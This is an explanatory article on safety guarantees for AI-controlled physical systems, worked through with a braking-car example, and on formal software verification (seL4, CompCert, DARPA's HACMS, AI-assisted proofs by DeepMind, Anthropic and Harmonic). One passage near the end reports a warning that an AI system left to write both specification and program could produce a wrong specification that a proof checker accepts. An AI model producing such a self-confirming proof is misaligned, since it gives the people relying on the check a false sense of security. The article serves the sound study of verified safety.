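# Safety guarantees for AI in physical systems, compared with formal verification of software

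## What a safety guarantee says, and about what

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on a physical process. Cars, aircraft, power grids and automated factories are examples. Engineers call the physical process the plant, and the part that chooses actions from sensor readings the controller. In a car that brakes by itself, the plant is the moving car with its tyres and brakes, and the controller decides when to brake. The environment is the obstacles, road users and conditions that the controller has to cope with. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a separate component of the system.

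Errors in AI systems that control physical machines can kill people, so engineers look for stronger evidence than a record of successful tests. One source is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a formally described system has a stated property in every case the description allows. Programmers have applied it to ordinary software for decades. Extending it to machines that move is harder, and harder still when the controller is a trained neural network, or neural controller. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the behaviour of such a controller is difficult to predict because it depends on training data as well as programming.

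In May 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed guaranteed safe AI, a common framework for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative safety guarantees. The world model is a mathematical description of how the plant and its surroundings respond to the controller's actions. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that shows that the controller meets the safety specification within the world model. It produces a certificate, such as a proof, which may be very hard to find but which other people can check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, contrasts this with the usual practice of looking for examples of unsafe behaviour and patching them one by one, which cannot cover every input or every place where people will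 use the system. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme now funds work of this kind.

### A braking rule and its proof

A small example shows how the parts fit together. A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. When the controller orders the brakes on, nothing happens for 0.5 seconds, and after that the car slows by 5 metres per second every second. During the delay it covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. The braking itself takes 4 seconds and a distance of v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the deceleration: 400 / 10 = 40 metres. The car therefore needs 50 metres to stop. For any speed v, delay δ and deceleration b, the stopping distance is

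D = vδ + v²/2b.

The controller must start braking while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. In the world model, the car moves at constant speed and then brakes with constant deceleration. The safety specification requires that the car never pass the obstacle's position. Selvaraj and colleagues use the same requirement for an automated driving function that must stop for stationary obstacles.

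In the proof, let d be the distance in metres to the obstacle when the controller orders the brakes on, so d is at least 50. During the delay, the gap after t seconds is d − 20t, which shrinks to d − 10. After s seconds of braking, it is d − 10 − 20s + 2.5s². The gap keeps shrinking until s = 4, when the car stops d − 50 metres from the obstacle. Since d is at least 50, the gap is never negative, and the car stops at or before the obstacle. Because d stands for every permitted starting distance, the proof covers infinitely many cases, which test drives could only sample.

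A real controller reads its sensors at intervals. If it does so ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between readings, and a controller that waits for a reading of 50 metres may get 51 and then 49. To keep the rule, it must brake at any reading below 52. The safety controller that Selvaraj and colleagues model similarly tests whether full acceleration until the next check could break the requirement and, if so, overrides the driving software.

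### The program and the car

The calculation with d is about a car. Someone still has to write the braking rule as a program, and a second proof, about the code, would show that the program orders braking whenever the rule requires it, for every speed and distance it can receive. This would rule out errors such as a reversed comparison or a number too large for the memory allotted to it.

Neither proof can replace the other. Suppose an engineer mistakenly sets the threshold at 45 metres and a programmer implements it correctly. The proof about the code still holds, because the program does what its specification requires, but the car has only 35 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). If instead the threshold is right but the program contains a bug, the calculation about the car is still correct for the intended rule, but the car does not follow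 that rule.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), an essay that criticises hopes for guaranteed safe AI, describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the onboard programs fail. The guarantee did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or a short circuit or defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the total risk to software. By that estimate, a perfect proof of the code would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

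Proofs about code also rest on assumptions about the world, because they depend on a model of the computer. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), traditional software is correct relative to a machine model that is fixed and known, whereas robots operate in surroundings that their designers know only in part. The logical form is the same in both cases. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes it as M ⊨ P, meaning that the object M satisfies the property P, and adds a description E of the environment if M interacts with one. If M is a device driver, the program through which a computer operates a printer or a disk, E may be a model of the operating system, which is itself software that people wrote. If M is a car, E has to include the traffic. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone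 could even list all the variables that E should contain for a car in a city at rush hour.

The two proofs also have to be connected, because the calculation about the car uses real numbers with unlimited precision, while a processor rounds. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that connects them. It starts from a model that engineers have already proved safe and produces machine code through a chain of further proofs. The resulting program checks every action of a separate, unverified controller and corrects it where necessary. The chain proves that the running program follows the rule, but it doesn't prove that the model matches the real road.

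### From the model to the road

A safety proof for a physical system shows that a controller works within a model, but not that the model describes the real system. Platzer illustrates this with KeYmaera X, his proof assistant for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera X can prove that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell. Someone could rename the input file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and prove it again, but this would not make any car safer.

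Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, put the relation into a formula. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which holds of a model, from an operational guarantee G, which holds of a deployed system. What connects them is the assumptions, written A: conditions that must hold in the real system for a result proved about the model to apply to it. The formula is

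(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the material that engineers used to build it, such as training data or calibration logs, w is the real system, and e is the environment in which it operates. The letter u stands for all four together, because an assumption is a claim about how the model matches reality. The guarantee is that if the model has the property and the assumptions hold for this model and this real system, then the real system has the property. Li and colleagues also require each assumption to be falsifiable, so that someone could in principle find out that it is wrong.

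For the braking car, m is the pair of motion equations and x might be the records of brake tests from which the figure of 5 metres per second squared came. The actual car is w, and the road on a given day is e. The assumptions include at least these:

- the car's speed when braking begins is no more than 20 metres per second;
- the brakes respond within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared;
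- the obstacle stands still;
- the sensors never report the obstacle as farther away than it is;
- the computer runs the program as written.

The first two are inequalities. The stopping distance D grows with speed and delay and shrinks with stronger braking, so a proof for the worst permitted values also covers all better ones. It is enough to know a lower limit on the tyres' grip.

When an assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer rules out a crash. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is then 10 + 50 = 60 metres, and a car that starts braking at 50 metres reaches the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). A car that starts braking at 70 metres still stops in time, so a failed assumption does not always lead to a crash.

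If the obstacle moves, engineers can sometimes weaken the assumption and require a longer safe distance. The machine-checked proof in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) has the same braking term, v²/2b, and a second term, Vv/b, for an obstacle that may approach at any speed up to V. With V at 10 metres per second, the obstacle could come 40 metres closer during the car's four seconds of braking, and another 5 metres during the delay. The safe distance rises from 50 metres to 95, and the proof covers many more real situations.

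Assumptions can also allow a faulty controller to be proved safe. Selvaraj and colleagues show two ways this can happen in a proof assistant. In one, the modeller lets the environment react to the controller. For example, a car that never brakes is provably safe if the model always moves obstacles out of its way. In the other, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the controller would have to act, so the proof succeeds without testing the controller at all. The logic is valid in both cases. They propose extra provable conditions that a model with either defect cannot meet, though meeting them does not show that a model is right in general.

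*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measures how often the assumptions hold in practice for one controller. The controller is part of Autoware, an open-source platform for automated driving, and steers the car along a series of target points. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified model of the vehicle stays within a margin of its path and reaches each target within a set range of speeds. The proof does not cover Autoware's own code. Instead, a script compared recordings of that code in simulated drives with the model's conditions, step by step.

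The drives covered 163 tasks on a map of the Shinjuku district of Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in a more detailed one. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the proof's conditions held throughout in 83.9% of the recorded segments from the simple simulator and in 77.3% of those from the detailed one. In every one of these segments the car reached its target, as the proof guarantees. In the remaining segments the proof did not apply, although the car sometimes reached the target anyway. All the drives were simulated, and applying the proof to a real car would require further assumptions about tyres, sensors and roads.

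### Yes-or-no guarantees and bounds on probability

The braking proof gives a yes-or-no guarantee that, within the model, the car never passes the obstacle. Other guarantees limit the probability of failure. Li and colleagues write such a limit as Pr[collision] ≤ ε, where ε is a small number. They complain that papers often express uncertainty only through fixed worst-case limits, which leaves readers unsure how much protection they have against chance events.

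The car also illustrates the second kind. Suppose the brakes fall short of 5 metres per second squared in at most 1 emergency stop in 10,000, and respond too late in at most 1 in 100,000, while the other assumptions always hold. A collision can happen only if at least one of these failures occurs, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities, or 11 in 100,000 stops. This limit holds even if weak braking and late braking tend to occur together.

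In the dispute over guaranteed safe AI, Dickson argues that its advocates want proofs of a zero failure rate, while engineers only ever have estimates for machines in the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that this leaves out the guarantees between these two. One can prove a yes-or-no statement, such as that two subsystems will never run at the same time. One can also prove a bound on a probability, such as that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A weaker proof shows that a calculation will approach a correct limit if it runs for long enough, but not how close it has come so far.

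The reply is right on the logic, since a proved upper limit is more than an estimate. But a limit on probability rests on assumptions, as a yes-or-no guarantee does, and some of them are harder to check. A single bad stop refutes the claim that the brakes are never weak, but it takes a great many stops to test the claim that they are weak at most once in 10,000. That rate also has to hold in the conditions where the car is used. If the engineers measured the brakes in summer, the figure may not hold in winter, and the proof would then no longer support the limit on collisions.

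## How ordinary software is proved correct

One assumption behind the braking car is that its computer runs the program as written. Programmers can replace most of that assumption with a proof. They write a formal specification of what the program must do, then use a mathematical model of the programming language or the processor to prove that every execution the model allows meets the specification. A small program checks the proof.

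### The braking rule as a program

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the braking rule in cars that reach 60 metres per second (216 km/h). A programmer writes the rule in C, a common language for the small computers inside machines. The speed v is in millimetres per second and the distance d is in millimetres.

```c
int must_brake(int v, int d) {
    return d < v/2 + v/10 + v*v/10000;
}
```

The function returns 1 for "brake" and 0 for "carry on". The term v/2 is the distance the car covers during the half-second delay, and v/10 is the distance it covers between two sensor readings. The last term, v²/2b, is the braking distance at a deceleration b of 5,000 millimetres per second squared. At 20 metres per second the sum is 52,000 millimetres, the 52 metres that the rule requires.

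The specification consists of a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must then satisfy. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same arrangement for cryptographic code, where a proof covers every input that meets the stated preconditions. For the braking function, the precondition is that v lies between 0 and 60,000 and that d is not negative. Let E be the braking limit v/2 + v/10 + v²/10,000 in exact arithmetic. The postcondition requires the function to return 1 whenever d is less than E. It also requires the function to return 0 whenever d is at least 10 millimetres more than E, because otherwise a function that always returned 1 would satisfy the specification and the car would never move.

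A proof also needs a semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct of the language does. On most computers an `int` holds 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a multiplication gives a larger number, the C standard leaves the result undefined. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, a paper on verifying an operating-system kernel, therefore made their tools require a proof that the code respects each restriction in the standard. For the braking function, one requirement is that v × v never exceeds 2,147,483,647. The programmer cannot prove this, because it is false from 46,341 millimetres per second (167 km/h) upwards.

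On most processors, a result that is too large wraps round to a negative number. At 50 metres per second the correct limit is 280 metres, but the program calculates about minus 149 metres. The measured distance can't fall below a negative limit, so the car never brakes. The same happens at every speed from 167 to 216 km/h, but tests at lower speeds don't reveal the error.

The programmer can cure the overflow by doing the multiplication in 64 bits. The proof still fails, because integer division drops fractions. At a speed of 19,999 and a distance of 51,995, the exact limit is 51,995.4 and the car should brake, but the program calculates 51,994 and carries on. The error is about a millimetre and would hardly matter on the road. The programmer removes it by adding 3 to the sum:

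```c
return d < v/2 + v/10 + (long long)v*v/10000 + 3;
```

The proof now works. Let F be the program's sum before it adds the 3. Each of the three divisions rounds down by less than 1, so F is greater than E − 3 and no greater than E. If d is less than E, it is also less than F + 3, and the function returns 1. If d is at least E + 10, it is at least F + 3, and the function returns 0. The argument holds for every permitted speed and distance. A fast computer could also test a function this small by trying every speed with every distance up to 500 metres, some 30 billion pairs. Testing every case is impossible for larger programs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) quotes engineers at Amazon Web Services who call the number of states their code can reach astronomical.

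People make mistakes in long proofs, so they write them in a proof assistant, a program that accepts only steps allowed by the rules of logic. Isabelle, Lean and Coq (since renamed Rocq) are the best known. Coq has many features that help users find a proof, but it also builds a complete record of the proof, which a small kernel inside it checks. An error in the search features therefore cannot get a false theorem past the kernel. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system found the proof.

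### A kernel and its compiler

The seL4 microkernel is the best-known program with such a proof. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein and colleagues kept seL4 small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor).

They proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as the specification describes. The proof has three layers. The top layer, the abstract specification, describes what the kernel does but not how. For example, the abstract scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The middle layer specifies that the scheduler chooses by priority and in turn, and the C code at the bottom does this efficiently. The team proved that the middle layer allows everything the C code can do, and that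 the top layer allows everything the middle layer can do. This relation is called refinement. Together, the two theorems show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and cannot be compromised by malformed requests from the programs above it.

The correctness proof of the seL4 kernel took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries, and about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof specific to seL4 and about 9 into tools and languages. Designing and coding the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof work went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every operation, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". The team proved more than 150 of them. Adding one feature changed less than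 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the change broke many invariants that the rest of the proof relied on.

Before the C-level proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF (255), but one line of code checked for zero instead.

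Klein and colleagues listed what they had assumed rather than proved: the C compiler, the assembly code, the management of the processor's caches, the hardware and the boot code that starts the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the unverified boot code at 1,200 lines, which leaves 7,500 lines of C covered by the proof. The assumed parts, the specification and the proof checker form the proof's trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. The team has since made this base smaller. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports a proof that extends to the binary code for one family of ARM processors, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

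Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy verifies CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft. He proves that if a source program never does anything undefined, the compiled program behaves as the source prescribes, including in all its output. Anything proved about the source program therefore also holds for the compiled code. The theorem allows the compiler to reject programs, so, as Leroy notes, a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified but be useless.

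CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, about three quarters of which are proof. Leroy did not verify every algorithm directly. Deciding which variables share the processor's few registers is a hard search problem, so he left it to unverified code and verified a small checker, which uses the answer as a certificate and stops the compilation if two variables clash. The compiled code ran 7% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC at its first level of optimisation and 12% slower than at its second. CompCert now supports almost all of the 2011 version of C and four families of processors.

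Leroy ended with a list of what one still had to trust: the semantics of the two languages, the unverified parts at either end of the compiler, the software that turns his Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. Later testing found bugs in parts he had listed. Researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random programs and feed them to C compilers, and by 2011 they had found 325 bugs. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware, both outside the proof. About six processor-years of searching found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, though every other compiler tested had bugs in that section.

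### Hackers against verified aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA tried the method on vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Fisher and colleagues, who managed it, describe what was in effect a before-and-after experiment. The vehicles included cars, a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with two pilots or none. A "red team" of professional hackers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and all their documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator and fly it themselves.

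According to DARPA (2025), researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language designed to prevent programs from reading or writing outside their allotted memory. The team proved that the whole system had this memory safety and that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that every genuine, well-formed message that reached the quadcopter would eventually lead the motor controller to act. The red team again had six weeks and the source code, and this time could not break in.

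In the next, harsher test, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, which divided it into two compartments. One held the verified code, and the other held the ordinary operating system Linux with unverified camera software, as a real aircraft might. The researchers gave the red team full administrator rights over the Linux compartment, but in six weeks the hackers could not break out of it or disturb the flight. The quadcopter kept flying even when they attacked from inside the compartment during a flight and destroyed the camera software.

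Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter in a similar way. In 2013 the red team had gained enough control of the original to crash it or send it anywhere. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack took over some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA's account says two test pilots were on board. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later attacked the quadcopter without success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

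The hackers' failure is strong evidence that the rebuilt vehicles were much harder to break into. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the proofs alone, because the researchers had also replaced the quadcopter's processor, added checks on who was sending commands and reorganised the software. The theorems were also about security and covered a command's path only as far as the motor controller, so they did not show whether the aircraft would stay up in a strong wind. Fisher and colleagues excluded attacks by people with physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct.

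### Why a program needs no model of nature

The car's world model is its motion equations, and the program's is the semantics of the language and the processor. Programs can be modelled this way because, as Klein puts it in *Correct OS kernel?*, they are "just mathematics in the end". A processor has a finite memory, and each instruction changes the state of that memory according to a published definition. The manufacturer builds the chip to follow that definition, so a mismatch between the two is a fault in the chip, whereas a mismatch between a road and the motion equations is an error in the equations.

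A good semantics can also be used for many programs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind defined a processor family's instructions, registers and memory before starting on the encryption software they wanted to verify. Those definitions can be reused for other programs. A brake model fitted to one car on dry asphalt is much less useful for other cars or road surfaces.

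Where a semantics has gaps, the people who write it can often assume the worst. Klein and colleagues let the programs that run on top of seL4 do anything to the memory they can reach, so the proof covers buggy and malicious programs too. This is an over-approximation, a model that includes every real possibility and some extra ones. They also left the behaviour of hardware functions as open as they could. This approach loses little in a computer, because the kernel can block whatever a program tries. It would not work for a car, because if obstacles could do anything, no distance from them would be safe.

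A machine can still behave differently from its semantics, most plainly when the hardware has a fault. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the obstacle is 40 metres away, and a stray particle flips one bit of the stored distance. The stored value can change from 40,000 millimetres to 105,536. The program then decides not to brake, which is correct for the stored distance but wrong for the real one. The error lasts until the next reading, a tenth of a second later.

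Another gap is side channels, through which a computer leaks information by way of something its semantics leaves out, such as the time a calculation takes. The seL4 team proved that, in a suitable configuration, no component can learn another's data without permission, but their proof does not cover leaks through timing. An attacker who learned a secret key this way could send a vehicle commands that its verified software would accept as genuine.

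A specification can be wrong too, as the braking threshold of 45 metres was. Klein and colleagues concede that a proof like theirs shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. But they argue that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about, and that the proof rules out whole classes of error. A correct specification can also cover less than it seems to. The blog kirancodes.me examines a compression program proved to return the original file after compression and decompression, for files under a gigabyte. The proof covers files the program compressed itself, but not damaged files or files built by an attacker.

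The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. In summer 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, to pass, according to Mereja's news digest *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Such bugs are rare, and Leroy ranked the proof assistant as probably the least of his four concerns. He thought the most delicate was whether a semantics agrees with the language standard and with what programmers do in practice.

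### Cheaper proofs since 2025

For years such proofs were so expensive that only a handful of small programs had them. AI has made them much cheaper. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that AI helped to verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the part of the compiler that checks how a program shares its data. The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which is four to five times as long. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a verification project on the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp, in half a day for less than $500. A comparable task had taken three specialists five months.

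DeepMind's project on Signal verified compiled code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the company's agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean in four weeks and proved that the code keeps messages protected before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. People worked with AI models on the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one and rechecked the 1% of the codebase that the agents had flagged. To test the method, the researchers put two old, long-repaired bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the copy was insecure. The test matters because a specification that is too weak would let a broken program pass. The proof covers only part of Signal, and in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind says there is "a long distance to go" before the method reaches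 all software.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem instead applied proof to many libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Anthropic's model Claude turned existing automated tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. Entry points are the functions through which other programs call a library. The proofs cover machine code and were checked by the proof assistant Rocq. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions. Not crashing is a much weaker property than the functional correctness of seL4, since a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers. The results also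 hold only for programs that do one thing at a time, on a modelled version of Linux.

When AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the harder part. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, two of seL4's verifiers, warn in Inc. Russia's report that developers who let AI write the specifications as well may get a false sense of security. An AI system that misinterprets the task could write a wrong specification and a program that meets it, and Lean would accept the proof. DeepMind guarded against this with human review, which takes experts' time no matter how quickly the proofs are produced.

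The new tools have also reached machines that control physical processes. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme moved in the opposite direction, widening its work from physical systems to software. The start-up Harmonic first applied its AI system Aristotle to mathematics. In late 2025 Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark. On 27 October 2026, according to CNA, the company announced that Aristotle could verify programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. In an account released with the announcement, DIII-D, a US fusion laboratory that uses magnets to confine extremely hot gas, or plasma, said Aristotle had recreated some of its control code in four hours from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt.

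Plasma control software for fusion reactors is a natural candidate for formal verification. *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (2025) warns that a complete failure of the control system in a future power reactor could let the plasma escape control and damage the reactor, so its code has to behave predictably in every edge case. The code must also respond within microseconds, and a proof that it calculates the right answer does not show that the answer arrives in time unless the model of the computer includes time. A proof that the code does what a research paper prescribes also does not show that the paper is right about the plasma. The physics still has to come from experiments on the reactor.

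For the braking car, a proof about `must_brake` covers the part of safety between the sensor reading and the brake command. If the proof extends to the machine code, it no longer has to assume that the computer runs the program as written, only that the processor works as its manual describes. The assumptions about the tyres, brakes, sensor and obstacle remain as uncertain as before. If a neural controller replaced the function, the same kind of proof would show only that the computer had done the network's arithmetic correctly, and the command could still be bad.

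## Modelling the physical world

Engineers who want a proof about a program can take their model of the computer from the processor's manual. For a proof about a car, they have to write the world model themselves, because no manual gives the grip of a tyre on a particular road. They then have to find out how closely the real car agrees with the model.

### What a world model contains

A world model starts from the state, the few numbers that describe the plant at one moment. For the braking car these are its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write them out for a benchmark in which a neural controller must stop a car short of a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, the distance d changes to d − 0.05v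 and the speed v changes to

v − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40u),

where u is the braking command, a number from 0 to 1. The car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared when the controller does nothing and by 7.93 when it brakes fully. The upper limit on u is an actuator limit. Without it, a controller could pass the proof by ordering more braking than any car can deliver.

Disturbances, such as gusts and slopes, push the state away from what the dynamics predict. The benchmark allows no disturbance, so its car always drives on the same road. The model also has to describe sensor error. In the benchmark, the controller must use a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, which varies with light and weather, to estimate distance. A model of a real street also needs rules for what pedestrians and other drivers may do. The benchmark needs none because its obstacle never moves.

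### Motion and switches

A car moves continuously, but its computer makes decisions at separate moments. A hybrid model combines the two. It has several modes, each with its own equations of motion, and conditions called guards that determine when the system switches from one mode to another. A switch can also reset a variable. The braking car needs four modes:

- cruising, at constant speed;
- waiting, after the brake command, with a timer that starts from zero;
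- braking, with the speed falling by 5 metres per second every second;
- stopped.

The guards are a distance reading below 52 metres, a timer reading of 0.5 seconds and a speed of zero. The "stopped" mode is easy to forget. Without it, the braking equation would keep reducing the speed below zero, and the model car would reverse away from the obstacle. The car would still never pass the obstacle, so the safety proof would succeed without exposing the mistake.

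Switches also turn small differences into larger ones. At a reading of 51.9 metres the car brakes at once, but at 52.1 it continues for another tenth of a second, travelling 2 metres. If the sensor may be wrong by 20 centimetres, the proof has to cover both branches, and every further switch can split them again.

### Three ways to describe ignorance

Nobody knows exactly how strongly the brakes will work at the next stop. A model can represent this uncertainty as a set of possible values, such as every deceleration from 4 to 6 metres per second squared. The proof must then hold for all of them. This gives a yes-or-no result, without showing how often weak braking occurs.

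A model of the physical world can also use a probability distribution. Suppose a car's brakes slow it by less than 5 metres per second squared in 1 stop in 100 on wet roads and 1 in 10,000 on dry ones. If the car makes a tenth of its stops in the wet, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 11 in 10,000. This rate depends on the share of stops made in the wet, so it will be too low for a car sold in a rainier country.

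Engineers who know only that the wet share lies between one tenth and four tenths can use a set of distributions, one for each possible share. The proof has to cover the worst of them, which gives about 41 in 10,000. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability can express, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can justify a single probability. They suggest similarly modelling each person as a class of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the safety specification against every one. The model then stays readable, because it does not have to predict what anyone will do.

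The model itself may also be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that checks its surroundings ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is only about 96.5%. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to a crash.

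### Over-approximation and its price

The braking proof assumes that the car slows by at least 5 metres per second squared. On the wet road in the earlier example, it slows by only 4, so it needs 60 metres to stop and hits the obstacle if it starts braking 50 metres away. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because the car does not meet the assumption.

The usual remedy is over-approximation. The engineers replace the single figure with every deceleration from 4 m/s² upwards, so the model includes the wet road, the dry road and some conditions that may never occur. A proof about this larger model has to allow 60 metres for braking, but it covers both roads. Over-approximation also allows for some errors in the form of the equations. For example, real brakes do not slow a car at a constant rate, but the proof still holds if the rate never drops below 4 m/s².

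The car now brakes 10 metres earlier than it has to on a dry road. It could instead keep the 50-metre rule and drive at no more than 18 metres per second (65 km/h). If the model must also include ice, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 210 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. To stop within 50 metres, it could drive no faster than 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h), even when there is no ice. Engineers therefore have to decide which conditions to leave out of the model, and the safety guarantee assumes that those conditions don't occur.

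A tool that computes the reachable set, meaning all the states the car can get into, usually has to simplify the set's shape, which adds further caution. Suppose the car brakes from 20 metres per second at a constant deceleration between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. After two seconds, its speed is between 8 and 12 metres per second and it has travelled between 28 and 32 metres. The fastest car has also travelled farthest. If the tool stores the two ranges separately, it also includes a car that has travelled only 28 metres and is still moving at 12 metres per second, which no constant deceleration could produce. The next step of the calculation starts from these impossible states as well as the possible ones.

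A verification tool can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. An earlier tool divided the starting states of the greyscale version of the braking benchmark into 10,000 cells and could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of these by combining several methods of calculation, using 1,043 hours of graphics processor time. Only one of the 3,868 cells contained a crash, and the rest were safe within the model.

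### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions behind such proofs. From the 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They copied out each guarantee, the conditions it depended on and any statement of what would happen if a condition failed, leaving out conditions that nobody could test, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They then labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they merged and split until every case fitted, and grouped the tags into four categories. They applied 637 tags in all and coded a sample of 10–20% twice as a check.

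| Category | Share of tags | What it covers | Example from the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the form and accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | a fixed lower limit on deceleration describes the brakes |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, human behaviour, faults, tools such as simulators | the obstacle stands still |
| Physical | 18.7% | physics, actuator limits, starting states, timing | the brakes respond within 0.5 seconds |
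| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensors and the software that interprets their readings | no reading puts the obstacle farther away than it is |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but safety guarantees relied on assumptions about perception less often than performance guarantees did. The papers seldom stated what they required of a neural network and usually treated it as another mathematical function. Many safety guarantees held only from a particular set of starting states. The braking proof is similarly limited, covering only speeds up to 20 metres per second.

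One paper in the survey did state its sensing assumption precisely, as at most k missing measurements in every window of m. If the braking car missed at most one reading in any three, it would travel up to 4 metres between good readings, and the threshold would rise from 52 to 54 metres. An assumption in this form can be used directly in the calculation, and a program can check it by counting missing readings while the car drives.

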